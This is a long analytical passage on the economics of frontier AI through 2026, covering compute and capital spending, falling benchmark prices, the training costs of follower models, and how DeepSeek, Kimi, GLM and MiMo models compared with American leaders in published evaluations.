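Anthropic spent about 60% of its compute budget on research, which cost nearly as much as the company's revenue. The two followers spent far less on research compute, but it cost them 2.7 and 6.8 times their revenue. Investors therefore paid for much of the progress in 2025, both at the frontier and behind it.

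OpenAI's audited accounts show a similar pattern. Where's Your Ed At first published them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and TechSpot compares 2024 with 2025. Research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, more than the company's revenue in either year. The cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of running models for customers, grew slightly faster, from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion. Research spending includes salaries, but $10.59 billion of the 2025 figure went to Microsoft, which rents computers to OpenAI.

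Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its compute spending between 2025 and 2026. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. Revenue over the same period grew 13-fold to $33.2 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Revenue per dollar of compute and infrastructure spending therefore rose from about 58 cents to $1.77.

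Suppose Anthropic's methods became four times as efficient over the year, as Amodei guessed for training, and the gain also applied to serving customers. The company could then have repeated everything it did in the first nine months of 2025 for roughly $1.1 billion. It spent 17 times that rather than keeping the savings. The filing does not show how much of the increase went into training, and a good part must have gone into serving many more customers.

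Efficiency gains can also go into serving models to users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as many agents. Amodei writes in his essay that savings go entirely into smarter models. The accounts fit a looser version of this claim, that savings go into both smarter models and much more use of them.

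*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) argues that scaling would stall without regular efficiency gains because extra compute reduces loss so little. In Lu's formula, avoidable loss is proportional to accumulated compute raised to the power −0.063. Over ten years of constant resources, that loss would fall by 14% if efficiency never improved and by 31% if it doubled every 16 months. Lu therefore sees DeepSeek-V3 as a response to the pressure of scaling, not an exception to it. This gives the leaders a good reason to reinvest their savings but not to raise their budgets, since the formula assumes a constant budget. It supports the weaker form of Amodei's claim, while the stronger form depends on how much customers and investors will pay.

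### Capital spending

The sums in the news are mostly capital spending by large technology companies on data centres and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That was also 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which implies a total of about $250 billion for that year. Tom's Hardware put the 2025 total at about $410 billion, and the companies' forecasts for 2026 add up to between $720 billion and $740 billion.

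| | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

These sums cover more than the cost of the frontier. Epoch AI points out that the leading developers do not use most of the world's AI compute. The rest runs other companies' software, advertising systems and smaller models. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) adds that some of the money pays for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Anthropic's third-quarter bill for compute and infrastructure was under 5% of what the four companies spent on construction and equipment, although rent and construction are not strictly comparable.

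Capital spending limits how much compute the developers can rent, and their share of the world's AI compute is growing. OpenAI's computing power has increased about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI finds that since 2023, spending on compute has risen fourfold a year at Anthropic, from $433 million, and threefold a year at OpenAI.

### Old scores get cheaper while records get dearer

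Prices offer a second test. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price anyone charged for those tokens, on dates between April 2024 and November 2025. They then fitted the equation

ln(price) = a + b × ln(y / (1 − y)) + c × t

in which the price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, y is the model's score and t is the date in years. The coefficient c gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score. They concentrated on models that offered the best score for their price when they appeared, since a sensible customer would choose among those.

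The price of achieving a fixed score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME, a mathematics competition. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming tasks, it fell 4.7-fold a year, but this estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its margin of error is wide enough that the price may have risen. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell about 31-fold a year for scores in the top range but only 1.7-fold for those in the bottom range.

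Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. This is compatible with the falling price of a given score because the two trends follow different models. Suppose the best model available costs $10 to run on an exam. A year later, a cheaper model gets the same score for $1 or $2, while a new record-holder gets a higher score and costs between $30 and $180. The new model may well cost less per token, but it is larger or writes far more reasoning before each answer, and the extra tokens outweigh the lower price. Amodei had expected the price of the best available model to stay about the same, which may be roughly true per token even though the cost per exam has risen.

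Part of the progress on benchmarks comes from spending more on computation when models are used. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the benchmarks constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast as they did without that control. The slowdown was much smaller on the mathematics and programming benchmarks. They report that AIME performance that had cost a dollar cost ten cents three months later. When they compared only record-setting models, controlling for price made no difference on GPQA Diamond, but that test included seven models, too few to show much.

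The estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year is based on price declines after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, it uses only open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to the cost of running them because anyone can offer them. For these models, the price of a fixed score fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Cheaper hardware cuts the cost of a given amount of computation by 30% a year, so dividing by 1.43 removes its effect and leaves declines of 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold.

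Competition seems to have mattered much more on AIME than on GPQA Diamond. Prices for all models fell 2.5 times as fast as those for open-weight models on AIME, compared with 1.15 times as fast on GPQA Diamond.

The threefold figure is uncertain, with 90% intervals running from about 1.4 to 7.9, and it depends on counting only the models that offered the best value. Across all the open-weight models, the hardware-adjusted price on GPQA Diamond did not fall. "Algorithms" here also includes better data, mixture-of-experts designs and distillation, so some of the gain may have come from copying stronger models. The estimate measures the cost of running a model, although Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this tracks the cost of reinforcement learning, in which a model must generate many answers.

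At the end of 2025, open-weight models had the best GPQA Diamond scores at low and moderate prices, while closed models mostly held the highest scores overall.

### What trailing costs: projects that publish their budgets

A few developers state what they spent on training, and their figures show the cost of catching up more directly. The longest series of these figures is for GPT-2. OpenAI trained it in 2019 on 32 of Google's chips for a week, which works out to $43,000 at the rental prices of the time. In July 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, reproduced it in 24 hours on a single machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, for $672. In early 2026 his nanochat project did it in about three hours on the same kind of machine, for $73.

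The last two runs used the same hardware, so the intermediate result shows the gain from better software, methods and data alone. Training time fell eightfold in about a year and a half, or nearly fourfold a year. That is close to Amodei's guess and well above the 1.9-fold a year estimated for the whole period since 2019. The comparison is approximate, though, because the two runs used different tests for matching GPT-2. All three prices cover only chip rental for one successful run, not staff or failed attempts.

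Larger projects give a better idea of what an institution would pay. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, put the cost of its open model OLMo 3 32B at $2.75 million in late 2025. That figure covers 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips at $2 an hour each, and excludes salaries and earlier experiments. The reasoning version roughly matched o1, OpenAI's frontier model from a year earlier, on competition mathematics but was well behind it on science questions. It also learned from reasoning written by stronger open-weight models, which others had paid to train.

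Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre developed Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters. They reported using about 6 million chip-hours on a public supercomputer, which would cost about $12 million at Ai2's rate. They also excluded training data from websites whose owners objected and covered more than a thousand languages, so they were not trying to match a leader as cheaply as possible. On basic tests of language and reasoning, Apertus did about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was then a year old and had not been at the frontier at release.

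Arcee, a small American company, published the most complete spending figure. It spent about $20 million on its Trinity family of models, including chips, salaries, data and storage. The largest, Trinity Large, was released in January 2026. Arcee judged its first version roughly level with Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. Meta had presented Maverick as a rival to GPT-4o, a frontier model from May 2024.

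| | Stated cost | What it covers | Comparable earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat, early 2026 | $73 | Chip rental for one run | GPT-2 (2019) |
| OLMo 3 32B, November 2025 | $2.75 million | Chip time for the released model | o1 (2024), in mathematics only |
| Apertus 70B, September 2025 | 6 million chip-hours, or about $12 million | Chip time for the released model | Llama 3.1 70B (2024), on basic tests |
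| Trinity Large, January 2026 | $20 million | Chips, staff, data and storage for the whole family | Llama 4 Maverick (2025) |

By the developers' own comparisons, none of the four projects matched a contemporary frontier model across a broad range of tasks. They spent between a few million and twenty million dollars to reach levels that the leaders had passed one or two years earlier, so they were trailing the frontier. Trinity is still impressive, because Arcee paid for its staff, its data and several models with about the same money that Amodei said it took to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, a few tens of millions of dollars. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $20 million on compute every four and a half hours.

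### Whether cheap followers cut off the money

Leading labs can reinvest their savings only if they have revenue, or at least investors who expect it. Followers might therefore undermine Amodei's argument without ever reaching the frontier. If they sell the previous generation's capabilities for very little, leaders must cut prices, profits disappear, and nobody can afford the next, larger training run. Frontier training would then stop getting more expensive because the leaders had run out of money.

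The journalist Lovely described this danger in early 2025, when DeepSeek was selling R1 for about a twenty-seventh of the price of OpenAI's o1. Amodei's defence was that DeepSeek's efficiency was only what the trend predicted. Lovely argued that, if so, American companies had presumably made similar gains already and kept the difference as profit. A price war would then lower their prices without lowering their costs. Lovely expected AI to become a commodity, and noted that investors do not usually value commodity producers at dozens of times their revenue.

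Demand has so far grown much faster than prices have fallen. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later. OpenAI took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, and Sacra estimates that its annualized revenue had reached $40 billion by July. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as Anthropic and OpenAI.

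That last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a cheap rival can reduce the leader's revenue without winning many customers, simply by giving the leader's customers a reason to ask for a discount. Anthropic's filing includes a rare measurement of this effect. Between the second and third quarters, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million, or about 3% of the $17.6 billion it would have earned from the same usage without them. Some customers may also have used more because the price was lower. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have caused the reductions, but the filing does not separate reductions made in response to competitors from discounts Anthropic would have offered anyway.

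Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and charitable gifts, fell from 19% to 15%. The company attributes the drop mostly to $5 billion of compute that it had to rent on expensive short-term contracts. Anthropic had more demand than it could serve cheaply, whereas Lovely's price war would have led to falling revenue and spare capacity.

Competition from followers may even push leaders to spend more. Epoch AI argues that a company with a short lead will struggle to hold a market with a fixed level of capability, so it must keep improving its models or offer something else, such as better integration with customers' software. Leaders have little time to do this. If the price of a top score falls 31-fold a year, as in the price records of Gundlach and colleagues, it falls by more than half in three months. A company that stopped improving its best model would soon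 be selling a commodity, as Lovely feared, and the surest way to avoid this is to release a better model. This race can continue only while each new model earns enough, quickly enough, to satisfy the people who funded it.

### The strain on cash

By the autumn of 2026, the companies that build the data centres were the financial weak point. Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026) reports that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft grew by an average of 60% in 2025, while their revenue grew by 16.5%. The Next Web (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that capital spending was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment, only 23%. At those rates, the five largest spenders (these four and Oracle) would be spending more than they generated by about the third quarter.

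The forecast was about right. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital spending. In the third quarter it was roughly −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet and −$2.1 billion at Meta, but $18.6 billion at Microsoft, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The four companies' combined free cash flow was about −$26 billion. AI was not the only cause, since Alphabet also paid a $5.2 billion European fine, and Microsoft's figure was higher partly because suppliers delivered some of its capacity late.

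A company can have negative free cash flow without failing, because data centres cost money at once and earn it back over years. Revenue at the three largest cloud businesses grew between 39% and 103% in a year, and Meta still held over $82 billion in cash and securities. But investors now have more say in the spending, because a company can ignore them for a while only if it builds out of its own cash flow. Alphabet had already raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, writes that the boom now depends on "the continued kindness of capital markets".

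Conditions in those markets worsened. Meta's shares fell 7% the day after it published its results, and Alphabet's fell 12.6% on 29 October, their largest one-day drop ever. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%. Reuters attributed the sell-off to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. An index of chipmakers' shares fell by a quarter over October and November.

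Some developers are more exposed than others. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still held $131 billion. But it has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Of that, $70 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. OpenAI has less room. It projected that it would spend $278 billion more than it took in between 2026 and 2030, so its plans depend on investors remaining willing to fund it for years.

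The companies had not yet cut back when they last gave forecasts, in October. Meta raised the lower end of its spending range, Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion because of the late deliveries, and Amazon said it would spend considerably more in 2027. These forecasts preceded the worst of the fall in share prices, so the forecasts for 2027 will be the first to show whether more expensive capital has made the leaders limit their budgets.

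## DeepSeek, from V3 and R1 to V4

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, while American companies were raising their budgets. Both models came close to American models whose developers had far more money, which seemed to show that the larger budgets were unnecessary. Comparing DeepSeek's later models with American ones shows whether it stayed close.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

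V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, or just under two months. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000 chip-hours, and the later stages of training took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get a training cost of $5.576 million.

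That figure is a calculated cost rather than a record of what DeepSeek spent. It leaves out staff, data and the price of buying the chips, as well as the earlier research and experiments that DeepSeek says it excludes. It almost certainly also leaves out the cost of training a teacher model. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek distilled reasoning into V3 from a model in the R1 series. Training even the first version of R1 took about 101,000 chip-hours, twenty times the 5,000 that DeepSeek reports for that stage of V3's training.

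Estimates of DeepSeek's total resources are much larger than V3's stated cost but much less certain. Amodei cited press reports that the company had 50,000 Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H800. If those reports were right, V3's cluster was about 4% of the company's stock, and renting the whole stock for a year at $2 per chip-hour would cost $876 million, or 157 times V3's stated cost. The number did not come from DeepSeek, and it is unclear how many of the chips were available for research while V3 was in development. But even if DeepSeek had only 10,000, a year's rent would cost $175 million, or 31 times V3's stated cost. V3's final run was therefore probably a small part of what DeepSeek spent.

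### How DeepSeek saved compute

The largest saving came from the mixture-of-experts design. For each token, a router selects the few experts that score highest for it and combines their outputs. A few shared experts also process every token. V3 therefore does about an eighteenth of the computation it would if it used every parameter. The real saving is smaller, because a dense model would not need 671 billion parameters to perform as well as V3.

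Routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others poorly trained and their chips idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted the router's scores after every training step, lowering them for overloaded experts and raising them for underused ones. The adjustment affects only which experts the router selects, not how much weight their outputs receive.

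V3 also saves memory. As a model writes, it compares each new token with the earlier ones. It stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token so it doesn't have to recompute them. This key-value cache grows with the text and can fill a chip's memory. V3 instead stores one short, compressed set of numbers per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. This helps mainly when the model is in use, but also during reinforcement learning, when the model must generate many answers.

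DeepSeek also did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the commonly used 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers take up less memory and chips can process them faster, but rounding errors can spoil a long training run. By its own account, DeepSeek was the first to show that this worked on an extremely large model. Finally, it scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data travelled between machines, which was especially useful given the H800's slower connections.

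Josephson attributes much of V3's success to its expert design, compressed cache and low-precision arithmetic. DeepSeek published all three methods, so richer rivals could adopt any they lacked.

### What reinforcement learning added

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares V3 with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 benchmarks. V3 scored higher on 14, including all the mathematics tests, but Sonnet was well ahead on PhD-level science and on repairing real software. This is better than Amodei's judgement of V3 would suggest, although DeepSeek chose the benchmarks. Neither model was at the frontier when V3 was released. A version of OpenAI's o1 dated nine days earlier solved 79.2% of the problems on AIME 2024, against V3's 39.2%.

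R1 closed that gap. DeepSeek started from the pretrained V3 and first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning alone. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program rewarded answers that were correct and in the required format, and then compared each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

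Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time, and DeepSeek had paid for one when it pretrained V3. Comparing answers within each group also replaces a second model, usually of similar size, that the standard method trains to evaluate answers.

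R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during training, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew longer, and it began to check and correct itself without having seen worked examples. But its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with thousands of readable examples, then combined further reinforcement learning with training on about 800,000 selected answers.

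Guo and colleagues report that all this took 147,000 H800 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. That is about 5% of V3's cost, but training R1 required V3, and the two together cost $5.87 million. The $294,000 also excludes preparatory experiments with a smaller model on older chips.

The table shows all ten benchmarks for which Guo and colleagues report scores for both R1 and o1. The scores are percentages, except for the Codeforces rating.

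| Benchmark | R1 | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 90.8 | 91.8 |
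| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 and o1 each led on five benchmarks. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and most programming, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning, but was far behind on factual questions, which depend more on what a model absorbs in pretraining. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China and used the scores OpenAI had reported. Users also rated the two models similarly on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. Four days after its release, R1 tied for first with o1 and a Google model in the site's style-adjusted ranking.

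R1 came out about a month after the version of o1 that it matched, and four months after o1-preview. OpenAI had by then announced a stronger successor, o3, but had not released it. R1 was the closest DeepSeek came to the frontier on a wide range of tests, and the low cost of its reinforcement learning fits Amodei's explanation that the leaders were at a crossover point. The evidence for that explanation is incomplete, however, because OpenAI has not disclosed what it spent on the same stage of o1.

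### Whether DeepSeek stayed level

DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025. The next month, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published an evaluation of V3.1 and two versions of R1. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model tested beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. Another comparison found that one American model performed about as well as V3.1 on 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less to use on average.

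CAISI is not neutral, since its evaluations of Chinese models carry out a White House plan and the commerce secretary announced this one by saying that "American AI dominates". But DeepSeek itself gave a similar account two months later in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), writing that the gap between closed and open models "appears to be widening". It blamed inefficient processing of long texts, too little computation in the later stages of training, and weakness at tasks where a model acts as an agent.

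V3.2 was meant to fix these problems. DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on its later training as on pretraining, twice R1's proportion, as one would expect when the low-compute early phase of reinforcement learning ended. DeepSeek reported that V3.2 performed about as well as GPT-5, then four months old, on reasoning tests. An experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, matched Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, then the leading closed model, and reached gold-medal standard on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But DeepSeek had trained Speciale only on reasoning and let it write longer answers, so this was another match in a narrow field. The paper *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes the model's thinner knowledge of the world to its having had less training compute than the leaders' models.

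DeepSeek released a preview of V4, its next and bigger generation of models, on 24 April 2026. The larger version, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek also continued to make its models more efficient. V3.2 already compared each new token in detail with only 2,048 selected earlier tokens instead of all of them, and V4 also compresses the earlier text. With a context of a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation for each new token and 10% of its key-value cache.

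*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) estimates that V4 Pro trails the frontier by about three to six months. The paper places V4 Pro ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests and slightly behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agents, V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Claude Opus 4.5.

### CAISI's finding of eight months

CAISI published its own evaluation on 1 May 2026 and estimated the lag at about eight months. It chose its nine benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick ones that made V4 look bad. The benchmarks covered five domains, and two were not public: PortBench, which CAISI built to test whether a model can rewrite software in another programming language, and a restricted set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-2.

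| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, private) | 79% | 63% | 46% | no score |
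| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |

To combine the results, CAISI used a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

It then rescaled ability so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. Overall, V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

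The American frontier had risen by roughly 460 points in those eight months, so the 28-point margin of error on V4's score equals only about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests matters far more. On the five science and mathematics benchmarks, V4 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was two months old. It did worst on cybersecurity, PortBench and the puzzles, where it was far behind. CAISI gives each domain equal weight, and if those weights apply to these nine tests, those three make up half the total. The cybersecurity score is less certain than the others because CAISI estimated it from a sample of the tasks.

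Outsiders also cannot check the private tests. CAISI, a government agency with an interest in American leadership, wrote and graded PortBench and had published neither the test nor a detailed description of it. Keeping the questions secret prevents developers from training their models on them. V4 also scored well behind Opus 4.6 on the ARC puzzles, which come from an independent foundation, and CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, which makes an error in running the model less likely. But a low score on a private test does not prove that DeepSeek had tuned V4 to the public ones. Rewriting software and solving abstract puzzles require different skills from answering exam questions, and V4 may simply be worse at those tasks.

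CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI had excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Excluding the expensive models removed the comparisons in which V4's price would have looked best, but excluding those with weak public scores may have helped V4 by removing any cheap model that did as well overall but worse on the public tests. The result still shows progress since 2025, when an American model was clearly cheaper than V3.1, but it measures what users pay, which indicates little about what either model cost to train.

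The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cited the evaluation as evidence that Chinese models were losing ground. CAISI itself describes a fairly steady lead, with the American frontier usually about eight months ahead.

AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) described the August 2026 launch of the final V4 Pro as an attempt to regain ground on Chinese rather than American rivals. DeepSeek's cheaper V4.1-Flash, released in September, beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on some benchmarks. But Franzen (2026) reports in VentureBeat that early outside tests suggested good performance for the price rather than a clear lead in capability.

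### Matching without leading

DeepSeek held its position while its pretraining compute only tripled in 16 months, from about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3 to 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4 Pro. These estimates assume six operations per active parameter per token. If DeepSeek's chips did as much work per hour as they had for V3, V4 Pro's pretraining would have cost about $16 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Over the same 16 months, Epoch AI's trend of fivefold growth a year would have raised frontier training compute 8.6-fold. DeepSeek's training compute would then have fallen behind by a further factor of 2.9, which adds about five months to a follower's lag in the earlier example where the frontier's effective compute grows twelvefold a year. But the estimated lag shows no such increase. Amodei compared V3 with American models seven to ten months older, and CAISI put V4 eight months behind. These estimates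 used different methods, and frontier compute may have grown more slowly than the trend. If the comparison is roughly right, though, something made up for DeepSeek's shortage of compute. It could have been better methods, more reinforcement learning (which the calculation leaves out), or lessons from the leaders' own models.

R1 and V3.2-Speciale matched leading models in mathematics and programming, but DeepSeek has not released a model that beat every rival across a broad range of tasks. Its record is good evidence that efficient methods can keep a follower within a year of the frontier, and within a month or two in a new field of training, but it offers no example of a company taking the lead on a small budget.

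DeepSeek seems to have concluded that it needs more compute. It blamed V3.2's gaps in knowledge on too little compute, then used roughly three times V3's pretraining compute for V4. By August 2026 it was expanding its staff and computing capacity, according to AsiaOne. The website Live in the Future reports that DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in June, its first money from outside investors. The site is not a strong source, and its claim that this would pay for V3's training run 2,652 times over appears to divide dollars by chip-hours; the correct number is about 1,300. If DeepSeek spends even a modest part of that money on training, its next models will be weak evidence of what a small budget can do.

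## GLM, MiMo and Kimi: open-weight models near the frontier in 2026

By the summer of 2026, other Chinese developers had come as close to the American leaders as DeepSeek had. Z.ai, Moonshot AI and Xiaomi, a maker of phones and electric cars, took turns at or near the top among open-weight models between June and October. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro outranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index.

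That index is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs a set of benchmarks itself and combines the results into one score. It revises the set from time to time, so scores from different months may be on different scales.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, has 753 billion parameters. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 51 points on its index, nine fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model at the time. GLM-5.2 had been the cheapest model at its level, at $0.32 per task in the index. By mid-July, within about six weeks of its release, two American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, had reached the same score for $0.21 and $0.26.

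Moonshot compared GLM-5.2 with several American models on eight tests of office work and tool use, in a table reproduced by ProPakistani. GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model from the spring, on three tests and trailed Fable 5 on all eight. A joint assessment by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity as of June (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 overtook it in cybersecurity a month later.

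### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was much larger than earlier open-weight models. Moonshot's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Artificial Analysis also ranked K3 behind both, with 57 points to Fable 5's 60 and Sol's 59.

K3 did lead two rankings that Moonshot did not run. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that K3 scored 53% on AutomationBench-AA, a test of routine work in business software, more than any other model. K3 also entered at the top of a preliminary ranking on the site Arena, where developers choose the better of two models' web pages. It came third, behind Fable 5 and Sol, on GDPval-AA, which compares models on tasks from fields such as finance, healthcare and law.

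In Moonshot's own tests, K3 leads on more benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which a model works through a computer's command line. K3 scored 88.3 on it, above Fable 5, according to handyai's *Model Drop*. A model's score on such tests depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its work. K3 used Moonshot's own harness, while each rival was given its best score from any harness, according to the notes to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Using the best score helps the rivals, but K3 was still the only model run in software that its own developer chose for the comparison.

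Three months later, K3 scored 13% when Artificial Analysis ran it on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version of the test. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, scored 64%. We cannot tell how much of K3's drop came from harder tasks without Fable 5's score on the same version, but K3's 88% on the old version was a poor predictor of its score on the new one. On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) had warned that early benchmarks might overstate the model's reliability.

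K3 led open-weight models for about nine weeks and led AutomationBench-AA for at most three months. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 70% on that test, compared with 58% for K3.

### MiMo-V2.6-Pro

On 21 September, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro displaced K3 as the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Intelligence Index, with a score of 46, according to Franzen (2026) in *'Better than DeepSeek'*. It tied with Grok 4.7, which xAI released the same day, and beat Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is smaller and cheaper than Google's best model. Neither Grok 4.7 nor Gemini 3.8 Flash was the leading American model.

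A score of 46 can't be compared directly with K3's 57, because Artificial Analysis had changed its scale. K3 scored 44 on the version used in October. Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro scored 55 on that version, 11 points higher, though it would look slightly worse than K3 if compared with the 57. Artificial Analysis' undated page *Kimi K3 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424* gives K3 a third score, 60. Some of the component tests had changed too, since K3's rating on GDPval-AA was 1,668 in July and 1,534 in October.

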